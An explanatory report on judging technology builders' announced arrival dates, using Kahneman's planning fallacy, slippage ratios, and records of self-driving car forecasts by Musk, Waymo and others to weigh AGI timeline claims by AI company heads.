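# How far to trust technology builders' arrival dates: self-driving cars, fusion power and AI

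## What a builder's arrival date is

People and companies that develop a technology often announce when it will be ready. In this report, they are called builders, and the time they announce is called an arrival date. On 3 December 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, told shareholders he was 99% confident that the company's driverless system would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). The heads of AI companies give similar dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected it within two to three years. What should a listener conclude about 2027 from Musk's statement, or about 2029 from Hassabis's?

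How far to trust a builder's date depends partly on how earlier dates turned out. Scoring a date requires knowing what sort of statement it was and which event, or milestone, would make it true, and builders are often vague about both.

### Targets, plans, guesses and promises

Suppose a manager tells her engineers that the product ships in June, but privately thinks September is more likely. She chose June as a target to set the team's pace. If the team hits every target she sets, she is probably setting them too late, so a missed target is weak evidence about her judgment. But an outsider who overheard "June" and planned around it still loses three months if the product ships in September.

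A conditional plan gives a date that depends on something else happening, such as five years if the government pays for the pilot plant. If the money never comes, the plan goes untested and should count as neither a failed prediction nor a good one. The builder picks the condition, and sometimes meeting it is the hard part. Other people also tend to leave out the condition when they repeat the date.

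A best guess is the date a builder actually believes, but it can still be misread. If a builder names the date by which arrival is as likely as not, half of such dates should pass unmet, however honest and well informed the builder is. Misses count against the builder only when they make up well over half of such guesses. If the builder is 99% confident in each date, a much lower rate of misses counts against the builder, because only about one such forecast in a hundred should fail.

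A builder's date can also be a promise to buyers or investors who hand over money partly because of it. The promise may be worded exactly like a best guess, but if the builder misses the date, the buyers or investors bear the cost and have grounds to complain.

One speech can contain several of these. Ehsan describes Musk's 99% as a personal forecast, separate from Tesla's official guidance. A German wire report on the same meeting, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Musk: Tesla sollen 2027 überall autonom fahren können* (2026), says he would be "shocked" if the software did not work everywhere in 2027, but that availability would depend on regulators. So he gave a best guess about the software and a conditional plan for the service. Tesla's offer to sell individuals its Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, by the end of 2026 is closer to a promise, because it came with a price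 and the company had begun taking orders from invited customers. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) classifies nearly all of the announcements as targets.

Companies qualify their own dates. Tesla opened its January 2025 results call with the usual warning to investors that what followed reflected the company's expectations as of that day, and that results "could differ materially" (transcribed in Fortune, 2025). Formally, this makes every later date in the call a best guess, though investors may not hear it that way.

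### Capability, launch and wide use

The second ambiguity is what will have arrived. In an invented case, the head of a robotics firm says in January 2030 that machines will be filling hospital prescriptions within two years. Late in 2031, a machine in the firm's laboratory fills ten thousand prescriptions in a row without a mistake. After a slow regulatory review, the first hospital switches one on in July 2033. Half of all hospitals have one by January 2040.

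The forecast was right about capability, meaning that the technology works, with weeks to spare. It was a year and a half too early about launch, meaning that a customer can get it, and wrong by eight years about wide use. The firm's head can fairly claim that he was right, even though a hospital that stopped hiring pharmacists in 2030 can fairly say that he misled it.

Each milestone has different obstacles, so a technology can reach one and not another. Ehsan points out that driverless cars need more than capable software, because each country sets its own rules for cars with no driver, and insurers and courts still have to settle who pays after a crash. A launch can also come before wide use. Modern Robotics reports that Musk told the same meeting that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs in December and that he expected sales to grow during 2027. Delivering one of those cars before New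 Year would meet the launch date, but it wouldn't show when such cars will be common.

With AGI the problem starts earlier, because builders do not agree on what the capability is. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala writes that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala compares this with a January 2025 projection by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two or three years, and notes that the definitions differ. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI had already used those words when it released the model on 3 September 2026.

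So one builder spoke as if AGI had arrived, and a few weeks later another put it two or three years off. They need not disagree about what existing machines can do. At the September launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether the company was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that the word has become a marketing term. That may be too harsh on Brockman, but no observer can ever check whether a builder has met a milestone of that sort. Hassabis and Amodei word their milestones more firmly, but both describe what a system can do, and neither gives a year in which most offices or hospitals will depend on such systems.

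### The curriculum team

Even a sincere best guess about a milestone that everyone understands can be wrong by years. The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team that made such a mistake. He tells the story in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and in an excerpt from it, *Beware the 'inside view'*.

In the 1970s Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgment and decision making. The team he put together to design the course and write its textbook included experienced teachers, some of his students, and Seymour Fox, then dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, had run a few trial lessons, and felt they were making good progress. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, without discussion,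 how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. The answers centred on two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams developing a curriculum from scratch had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox, visibly embarrassed, said that about 40% of them had never finished. He could not recall any of the others taking less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman also asked how their own team compared with the others in skill and resources, and Fox rated it slightly below average.

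They argued for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years to finish. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

Fox knew how the other teams had done, but he had never connected that to his own estimate, which was among the optimistic ones. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of thinking that Fox had kept apart the inside view and the outside view. A forecast from the inside view starts with the case at hand, such as the plan, the chapters already written and the pace so far. A forecast from the outside view starts with how similar cases turned out and, at first, ignores what is special about this one.

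Kahneman gives two reasons for the team's error. They projected from the first chapters, which were the easiest and were written when everyone was keenest. They also could not have listed in advance the things that would delay them, which included divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies. Fox's answer accounted for such delays without naming them, because it was based on other teams that had had similar delays.

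His figures were worse than "seven to ten years" suggests. If 40% of teams never finish, half of all teams have finished only when five-sixths of the successful ones have. If the successes are spread evenly between seven and ten years, that happens at nine and a half years. An estimate based on this record that the team was as likely as not to meet would have been nearly five times as long as the team's own.

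Fox was recalling a handful of cases from memory. Kahneman says the closeness of Fox's range to the actual eight years was a fluke and should not count as evidence for the outside view. He claims only that past cases, if properly chosen, indicate roughly where the answer lies and can show that an inside forecast is far from it.

### The planning fallacy and the choice of comparison

This general error is called the planning fallacy. People tend to expect their own task to finish sooner than similar tasks have. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even after years of missing their own schedules. They also cited a study in which engineers underestimated how long repairs to power stations would take. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*,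 Kahneman describes the curriculum team's guesses as closer to a best case than to a realistic assessment.

Kahneman and Tversky explain late projects partly by arithmetic. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but a project with ten independent ways to be late, each with a 10% chance, has only about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of avoiding them all. A planner can therefore correctly judge each risk to be small and still set a date the project will probably miss. Kahneman and Tversky argue that adding some slack rarely fixes this, because people start from the original date and don't move far enough from it.

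Wishful thinking can contribute to the fallacy, but the two psychologists add that the fallacy often appears even when planners are penalized for underestimating. A builder may therefore sincerely believe a date that is much too early and have nothing to gain from giving it. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace over-optimistic forecasts to the same source, an inside view that bases predictions on plans and scenarios, and observe that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problem as unique.

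Taking the outside view requires a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster uses for comparison, and no fact settles which one is correct. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher guessing how a new book will sell, who could compare it with all hardback novels, books on the same topic, or the author's earlier books. The widest class has the most data but may include books that have little in common. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book could easily fall outside their range.

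Technologies that do not exist yet are even harder to forecast. Kahneman and Tversky counted the date of an effective cure for leukaemia among problems with little or no relevant record, where an expert has to rely on the details of the case. So a builder who says that no earlier technology resembles this one is making a reasonable argument, though it may not be true in a given case.

The two views can also be combined. Kahneman recommends starting with the average for the class and then adjusting for what is known about the case. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York would start with the average for the city's women, then guess higher on learning that her son is the star centre of his school basketball team. The estimate should stay near the average if the case details predict the outcome poorly, and depend almost entirely on those details if they predict it very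 well. In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky suggested a procedure for doing this, but said that nobody had yet tested it systematically.

### Measuring lateness

They also suggested a way of comparing projects that look nothing alike. The cost of a new aircraft and the cost of a new drug have little to do with each other, but the percentage by which each overran its budget reflects something they share, namely how realistic the planners were. The same trick works for time. The slippage ratio is the time a milestone took, counted from the day of the forecast, divided by the time the forecaster allowed. A ratio of 1 is on time and 2 means that it took twice as long. The curriculum team said two years and took eight:

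8 ÷ 2 = 4

A prediction is unresolved until its milestone arrives, and until then we know only a minimum for the ratio. Six years in, an observer of the team could have said only that its ratio was at least 3. Abandoned projects never get a final ratio, so averaging only the finished ones makes a field look more punctual than it was.

The ratio depends on which milestone the reader takes the date to mean. For the invented pharmacy machine, one sentence gives a ratio of just under 1 for capability, 1.75 for launch and 5 for wide use. Two people who quote different ratios for the same builder may have picked different milestones.

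Musk's "next year" runs out at the end of 2027, about thirteen months after he spoke. With a ratio of 2, Tesla's system would work everywhere in late January 2029, and with the curriculum team's ratio of 4, in March 2031. Nothing so far shows which ratio, if any, applies to him.

Counting from the day of the forecast also means that a builder who repeats the same forecast gets a different ratio each time. Suppose a builder says "within a year" every January for five years and delivers at the end of the fifth. The five forecasts have ratios of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The last forecast was exactly right, but when it was made it sounded the same as the other four.

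## Three ways to read a builder's date

By the fifth January, anyone who had heard that builder's earlier forecasts had good reason to ignore the new one, but it turned out to be right. A newcomer who believed it would have been right despite having less evidence. People listening to AI executives are in a similar position, and they mostly reason in one of three ways. Some discount the dates because builders in other fields have been late. Some give the dates weight because the builders know the work best. Others reject the comparison with other fields and want AI forecasts to rest on evidence about AI.

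### Discounting the date

The argument for discounting has four premises.

1. Builders of earlier technologies usually gave dates that were too early.
2. They did so for general reasons. They forecast from their own plans, they gained money or attention from early dates, and they mistook a working demonstration for a product in wide use.
3. The heads of AI companies also forecast from their own plans, and they raise money partly on what they say.
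4. Nothing about AI removes these causes.

If all four hold, a listener should move AI executives' dates later, by roughly as much as earlier dates slipped.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led a research group at MIT and has founded several robot companies, has argued this way for years. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) separates four processes that run at different speeds. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build in about a year. Mass adoption of a finished product takes twenty years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy has taken over fifty years of use at scale. He thinks forecasters go wrong when they see one process moving fast and assume the others will too. For example, every computer science graduate student had heard of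 the Linux operating system within five years of its start in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012.

Brooks's argument is a better reason to push back dates for wide use than dates for capability. He describes a "gold rush" phase, after an idea first works, when major improvements arrive every six months or so. Much of his argument may therefore not apply to an executive who predicts only what a system will be able to do. When a reader asked whether generative AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks answered that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all his examples. That is a good reason to demand evidence that AI is different, but it doesn't rule out the possibility.

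Brooks (2019), in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, derived a date for AGI from a date for self-driving cars. He argued that a machine with human-level general intelligence could drive, so AGI cannot arrive before cars that drive themselves anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then ran the start-up Aurora, had said that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off.

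A commenter pointed to interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, after which the cars would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks insisted that Urmson's figure was for cars that need no help anywhere, but the wording fits the commenter's reading better. If the commenter is right, the figure is for wide use and doesn't set a minimum for when a machine can first drive. The inference also works only if AGI is defined to include driving. In Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), a record of a January discussion between Amodei and Hassabis, Amodei predicts AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields by 2026 or 2027, but such a system might not be able to drive.

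Brooks was relying on a builder's date here, even though he was arguing for distrusting such dates. He explained that Urmson had spent over ten years on the problem: "If he says it is hard then we know that it is hard." Discounters can consistently distrust early dates and believe late ones, because a builder gains little by announcing a long wait.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own dated forecasts about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. Many readers thought them very pessimistic, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) Brooks found that he had been a little too optimistic overall. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he recalls that some people took great offence at this. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

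So even a deliberate sceptic may not have discounted enough. But many of his forecasts are only that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they come true however late the event is, or if it never happens. They show that he seldom underestimated a technology, but are much less useful for working out how many years to add to a builder's date. He did miss one large success, the speed at which Musk's company SpaceX increased its Falcon 9 launches, which he says grew 38% a year over eight years.

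People who doubt AI executives often compare them with Musk for another reason, which is that his dates keep slipping. By 2019, according to the statements Brooks quotes, Musk had moved his date for full autonomy from 2017 to 2019 and then to 2020. It is now 2027. If a breakthrough stays a year or two away however many years pass, listeners learn more about the speaker's habits than about the technology. Hassabis doesn't fit that pattern so far. In January 2026, according to Digital Watch, he gave even odds of human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. By October he expected AGI within two to three years. His date moved slightly closer, but nine months of one executive's statements is very little evidence.

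### Giving the date weight

Those who give the dates weight start from what builders know and control.

1. AI executives see results from systems that outsiders have not yet used.
2. They decide how much money and computing power to spend on a milestone, so their dates are partly decisions.
3. A technology that arrives late has still arrived, and a date that is a few years early can be more useful than one that is decades late.
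4. Outsiders have often expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

A listener should therefore start from the executives' dates and adjust them modestly.

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours takes roughly this position in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters first published in 2025 and since updated. The review accepts most of the case for discounting what company leaders say: people who run AI companies are likely to believe in AI, they want to raise funds, they have no special skill at forecasting, and they have been too optimistic in the past. It still gives their forecasts some weight, because they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. 80,000 Hours expects AI to progress more slowly than the leaders say, "but maybe only by a few years".

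80,000 Hours doesn't tally the leaders' predictions to support that ranking, but it gives more specific evidence against the outsiders. In a large 2022 survey, AI researchers expected that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. 80,000 Hours judges that AI could do it by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023. On that estimate, it took one or two years instead of the predicted five, a slippage ratio between 0.2 and 0.4.

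The review also follows Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. In 2020 its median forecast put AGI 50 years away, or around 2070, and by February 2026 the forecasters gave even odds of AGI by 2033. This is weaker evidence, because changing a forecast doesn't prove the earlier one wrong, and the 2033 date was two years later than the forecast from a year before. An outsider's error also doesn't make the insiders right, since the outsider's date could be too late and the insiders' too early.

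Controlling the budget helps a builder most in meeting a launch date, because a company that wants to ship in June can move staff to the project or cut features. It helps less when the obstacle is a regulator or a scientific problem nobody knows how to solve.

A reader of Brooks's 2019 post argued that late delivery is not failure. He wrote that a former employer had constantly told staff to temper their expectations, and the result was almost always too conservative, while his own enthusiasm was usually off by "a year or three". He preferred Musk's dates to the sceptics' "next-to-never". Whether he is right depends partly on how one measures error. If a builder says three years, a sceptic says thirty, and the technology takes nine, the builder is much closer in years, missing by six while the sceptic misses by twenty-one. Measured as multiples, their errors are about equal, at a factor of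 3 for the builder and 3.3 for the sceptic.

How far to trust a builder's date also depends on what people do with it. Brooks replied that people act on what someone with authority tells them, and that a driver who trusts a car too soon may take both hands off the wheel and die. But a government preparing for AGI may lose more by expecting it too late than too early.

### Rejecting the comparison

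People who discount builders' dates and people who give them weight both treat builders' track records as useful evidence. Critics of both groups deny that records from other fields help much in judging these dates.

1. Past cases predict a new one well only if it resembles them about as closely as they resemble one another.
2. AGI doesn't resemble self-driving cars or fusion plants that closely.
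3. When resemblances are loose, people can choose whichever cases support the answer they already favour.
4. Measured trends in AI, and models that state their assumptions, bear on the question more directly.

Forecasters should therefore work from the trends and models and leave the lateness of other industries out of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the first part of this case in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a message to the economist Robin Hanson. He wrote that no past situations were similar enough to AI to permit an outside view of when it would arrive. He gives a longer version of the argument in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010).

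Yudkowsky accepts the experiments that support the outside view. In one, people who wrote detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had with similar work in the past. A forecaster who ignores such a student's plans and predicts one day before the deadline will do well. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

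With AI, Yudkowsky argues, people disagree about which class of past cases to use. A commenter called taw had grouped belief in a coming "Singularity", an explosive growth in machine intelligence, with other beliefs that a new world is about to begin, and put their success rate at zero. Hanson had used the great accelerations of the past. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From these he extrapolated to a next phase that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest an even more drastic change. He calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Each person picks a class and gets a different answer, and nobody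 can say which class was right until afterwards.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to stop the argument and had spent more time than most people considering Yudkowsky's reasons. He said that the two views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. He suggested checking how others had fared when they reasoned with concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". Another commenter added that expecting a type of evidence to be weak is different from refusing to consider it. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to end discussion, but said that the post he had quoted did try to.

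Yudkowsky objected to using history to forecast AI itself. A builder's date is somewhat different because it is a person's estimate of when their own work will be finished. That makes it more like the student's estimate for an essay than a forecast of AI based on the invention of farming. Musk's previous dates for Tesla's cars are closely comparable to his next one. Using them to correct Hassabis's dates for AI is much harder to justify, because the person, the company and the technology are all different.

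Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, criticized the term "outside view" in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He argued that it originally meant forecasting from a reference class but had come to cover almost anything, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class. He worried that people were using the original method's good reputation to support reasoning that nobody had tested.

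One of Kokotajlo's examples closely resembles what discounters do. Someone feels that things generally take longer than people expect, decides to correct for it, and settles on "2x longer" while admitting that he ought to look for data. Kokotajlo allows this but wants people to call it bias correction, so that listeners can ask where the factor of two came from and whether other biases push the opposite way. A discounter can answer him by measuring slippage ratios over a stated set of cases.

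A later reviewer of the post thought Kokotajlo's ban on the term "outside view" was far too absolute. The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody gives those words up, and thought it would be enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept using "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either was better.

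People who reject the comparison don't all trust models that predict a date. Kokotajlo says he loves reference classes and trend extrapolation, and asks only that people use each where it fits. Yudkowsky prefers "weak, vague predictions" about what will eventually happen, and wrote in 2005 that anyone who tries to put a number on AI's arrival date is "screwed". His argument undermines precise forecasts from models about as much as those from history.

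### What each reading predicts

The period in Hassabis's October forecast ends in October 2029 at the latest. A discounter using a slippage ratio of 3 would turn Hassabis's three years into nine and expect AGI around October 2035. Someone following 80,000 Hours would add a few years and expect it in the early 2030s. Someone who rejected the comparison would set Hassabis's date aside and might turn to the *AI 2027* project's forecast. 80,000 Hours reports that the project gave roughly a 25% chance that AI coders better than any human would arrive in 2027.

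We can compare these approaches before 2035, because they also imply different things about predictions whose dates have already passed. If the discounters are right, AI executives' past predictions should have been late by about as much as builders' predictions in other fields, and seeing unreleased systems should not have helped the executives much. If the executives deserve weight, they should have predicted the same milestones more accurately than outsiders did. Both could be true to a degree, since executives could be consistently late and still be more accurate than everyone else.

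Those who reject the comparison should expect slippage ratios to vary so much between fields that one field's average is useless for predicting another's. They should also expect that a forecaster who already knows the measured trends in AI won't improve the forecast by considering how late other industries were.

### Where they part

The three camps disagree on four points.

1. How late builders are in a fair sample. Discounters usually cite famous misses, and builders who give bold dates may be unusual. Brooks himself quotes a December 2025 newspaper report in which heads of humanoid robot companies tried to lower expectations for their own industry.
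2. Why builders are late. If they plan badly or exaggerate to raise money, AI executives could easily do the same. If regulators and supply chains caused most of the delay, a forecast of what a piece of software will be able to do may escape it.
3. Whether AI executives' resolved predictions show the same pattern. A long enough record of their own would be a closer match than anything from cars or fusion, and even Yudkowsky's barrel would allow it.
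4. Whether AI differs in ways that affect dates. Amodei expects AI that writes code and does research to speed up the making of better AI, which no car or reactor does for its successor. Discounters answer that builders have always had a reason why their own case was special.

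## Self-driving cars: dates and results

People who discount AI executives' dates cite self-driving cars more often than any other technology. Between 2012 and 2019, leaders at Google, Tesla, Ford, General Motors and Lyft all gave dates for driverless cars, and most of those dates passed without the cars the leaders had described. Anyone in San Francisco or Phoenix can now order a driverless taxi, but how late the technology arrived depends on the company and the milestone.

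SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both while a person watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but the person must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within set limits, such as a mapped area or good weather. A Level 5 car could go anywhere a person could drive.

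Full Self-Driving (FSD), the software Tesla sells to car owners, is Level 2. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and is still owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, though Musk's "everywhere on Earth" nearly describes one. A Level 4 taxi that operates only in Phoenix fulfils a promise of driverless rides, but it doesn't help someone who bought a Tesla expecting to sleep on the way to work.

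### Thirteen dates that have passed and two that have not

| Who and when | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo took members of the public from April 2017 with a safety driver, and opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020 |
| Elon Musk, September 2014 | People can sleep in the car until they arrive, in five or six years | Not in a Tesla owner's car |
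| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, March 2015 | His son, then 11, will not need a driving licence in four and a half years | No driverless service was open to the general public by late 2019 |
| Musk, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
| Musk, January 2016 | An owner can summon a Tesla from across the country in about two years | Missed |
| Ford, August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel, in a ride service in 2021 | Ford moved the date to 2022, then gave up; its partner Argo AI closed in October 2022 |
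| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides within five years; private car ownership all but ends in big US cities by 2025 | Neither happened |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a touch by the end of 2017 | Missed; an owner reported a coast-to-coast trip without interventions around New Year 2026, sitting in the driver's seat |
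| General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Cruise began paid driverless rides in June 2022; GM stopped funding them in December 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | At least 3,600 cars of all makes in September 2026 |
| Musk, 22 April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | About ten in June 2025, with monitors on board |
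| Musk, January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with no supervision in June 2025 | Rides began on 22 June with monitors on board |
| Musk, 23 July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Tesla, 21 October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, inside robotaxi zones | Unresolved |
| Musk, 3 December 2026 | Tesla's driverless software works everywhere in 2027 | Unresolved |

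The table lists forecasts that people remember, so it can't show how often builders in general are late. Two of the thirteen dates that have passed look accurate if read generously. In 2012 Brin said that one could count the years on one hand, and within five years Waymo was driving Phoenix families around. But an employee sat behind the wheel, which few of Brin's listeners would have pictured. If the driver's seat had to be empty, his forecast was about three years too early.

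The other is Musk's date for Austin. Supercar Blondie's *How Tesla is getting on with the 31 predictions* treats the launch as on schedule, although Musk had said that the cars would run unsupervised and a Tesla employee rode in each one. Waymo had similarly promised a commercial service in Phoenix in 2018 and opened one that December with safety drivers. Both companies met a launch date by keeping a person in the car. Waymo took another 22 months to offer the general public rides without a safety driver. Tesla's count of miles with no monitor on board starts on 22 January 2026, seven months after its launch, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

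Urmson's remark about his son was a target, which he told a TED audience he and his team were committed to meeting. A year later, at a festival in Austin, he said that press estimates of three years and thirty years were both partly right, because the cars would reach easy places long before hard ones. That prediction fits the following decade better than any single date in the table.

### How Tesla's dates moved

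Musk's first long-range forecast was his most cautious. In 2014 he allowed five or six years for the technology and another two or three for regulators, which meant arrival between 2021 and 2023. Fifteen months later he predicted complete autonomy in about two years. In January 2016 he predicted that a car would be able to drive itself across the country when its owner called it. *Elon Musk’s wildest predictions about the future* (Chirinos, 2022) calls this one of his boldest forecasts.

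The 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis had some logic, though Tesla ended up starting with ten cars. Tesla had already sold hundreds of thousands of cars and expected to sell many more. If one software update could turn them all into taxis, it would have a fleet almost immediately, but the software wasn't ready. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years* quotes Musk as saying that he felt "very confident" about robotaxis the next year. He warned only that some regulators would take longer.

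In January 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that Elon Musk might finally be keeping his word, but warned that the software was still far from mature enough. That July, Musk told investors that Tesla would "probably" offer autonomous rides to "probably half the population of the U.S.", or about 170 million people, by the end of the year (CleanTechnica, *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered*, 2026). When the year ended, Tesla was serving parts of Austin with monitors on board and the San Francisco Bay Area with human drivers.

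In October 2026 Tesla changed the milestone as well as the date. Shareholders had asked when they could expect unsupervised driving in their own cars, and Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, answered that it would come in the second quarter of 2027. But he described owners adding their cars to the robotaxi fleet that Tesla manages. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that a car would therefore drive itself only where that service already operates. Lambert contrasts this with what Musk had been selling since 2016, a car that would take its sleeping owner anywhere.

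Six weeks later, Musk gave his 99% forecast for the whole world. The two statements could both be true if the software works in far more places than Tesla chooses to run it. Elluswamy's statement is the better guide for owners who want to know what their own car will do next summer.

For some owners, the date also depends on hardware. Musk conceded in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the older HW3 computer in the cars of people who had paid for FSD. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla skipped a question about those upgrades on its October 2026 call, though shareholders had voted it into the top five.

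Musk's dates for the supervised product have slipped too, though by much less. In January 2026 he said at Davos that he expected Europe and China to approve it by February. 刘 (2026) reports in *特斯拉股东大会划重点* that in December he was still hoping for both approvals that month. Ehsan notes that nine EU countries had approved it in the meantime.

### The same man on factories and finances

Musk may simply be late about everything. If so, his record on cars says more about him than about self-driving. Hudson Labs, a firm that sells research software to investors, has published a table of 151 predictions that he made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026, with a verdict on each. The 47 oldest, which run to January 2022, have had the longest to come true. Leaving out three that nobody can score yet, they divide like this:

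| Subject | By the deadline | Later | Not at all, or short of the figure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and robotaxis | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Everything else | 7 | 12 | 14 | 33 |

Musk's only autonomy forecast to come true on time is weak evidence that his dates can be trusted. On 12 October 2020 he said that Tesla would release a test version of FSD to a few drivers on 20 October, and it did. The release was only eight days away, and the drivers still had to watch the road. The only forecast to come true late was for the Austin service, which he had suggested for some markets in 2021. Hudson Labs dates it to June 2025, when safety monitors were still on board.

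Some of Hudson Labs' verdicts are open to dispute. Musk said that FSD would be "feature-complete" in 2019, and Hudson Labs counts this as a miss because the cars could not drive unsupervised. If he meant only that every driving feature would exist in some form, he was probably about a year late. Hudson Labs also counts his forecast of more than 500,000 deliveries in 2020 as a miss, though Tesla delivered 499,550 cars. The list includes three dates for one battery event, and three versions of the 2019 output forecast that he gave within two days. Counting each set once would raise the share of on-time predictions outside autonomy from 21% to 24%.

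The on-time rates alone don't prove that Musk's predictions were less reliable on autonomy than on other subjects. If he had a 21% chance of being right each time, he would get at most one of eleven predictions right nearly 30% of the time. The two groups differ in how long the misses lasted. Of the twelve predictions on other subjects that came true late, ten did so within seven months of the deadline. The slowest, for the Cybertruck pickup, came true almost two years late. Most of what he promised on autonomy for 2019 and 2020 still hasn't happened.

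His forecasts were most accurate for factories and profits. Tesla's Shanghai plant was building cars by the end of 2019, as he had said, and the company turned a profit in the quarter he named. He announced the sites of two other factories on time, but both opened about three months late. Tesla already knew how to build a car factory, unlike a self-driving car, which nobody knew how to build. But his forecasts of quantities were often far off even for familiar products. He aimed for 1,000 solar roofs a week by the end of 2020, but Tesla averaged about 32 a week in its best quarter. He predicted that sales would grow by 20–30% in 2025, but they fell, as Electrek's *Elon Musk’s top 5 Tesla predictions for 2025 that didn’t happen* recounts.

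So his habits explain only part of the lateness. Ford and General Motors, which had very different leaders, also missed their dates for driverless cars and then left the business.

### Where driverless taxis run in late 2026

Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it began accepting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and ride.

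Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates, which include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The estimates for all cities add up to at least 3,600 cars, less than a fifth of the 20,000 Jaguars that Waymo talked about in 2018.

California makes companies report their rides. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% on a year earlier. That is about 51,000 rides a day in Waymo's largest state, still a long way from a million.

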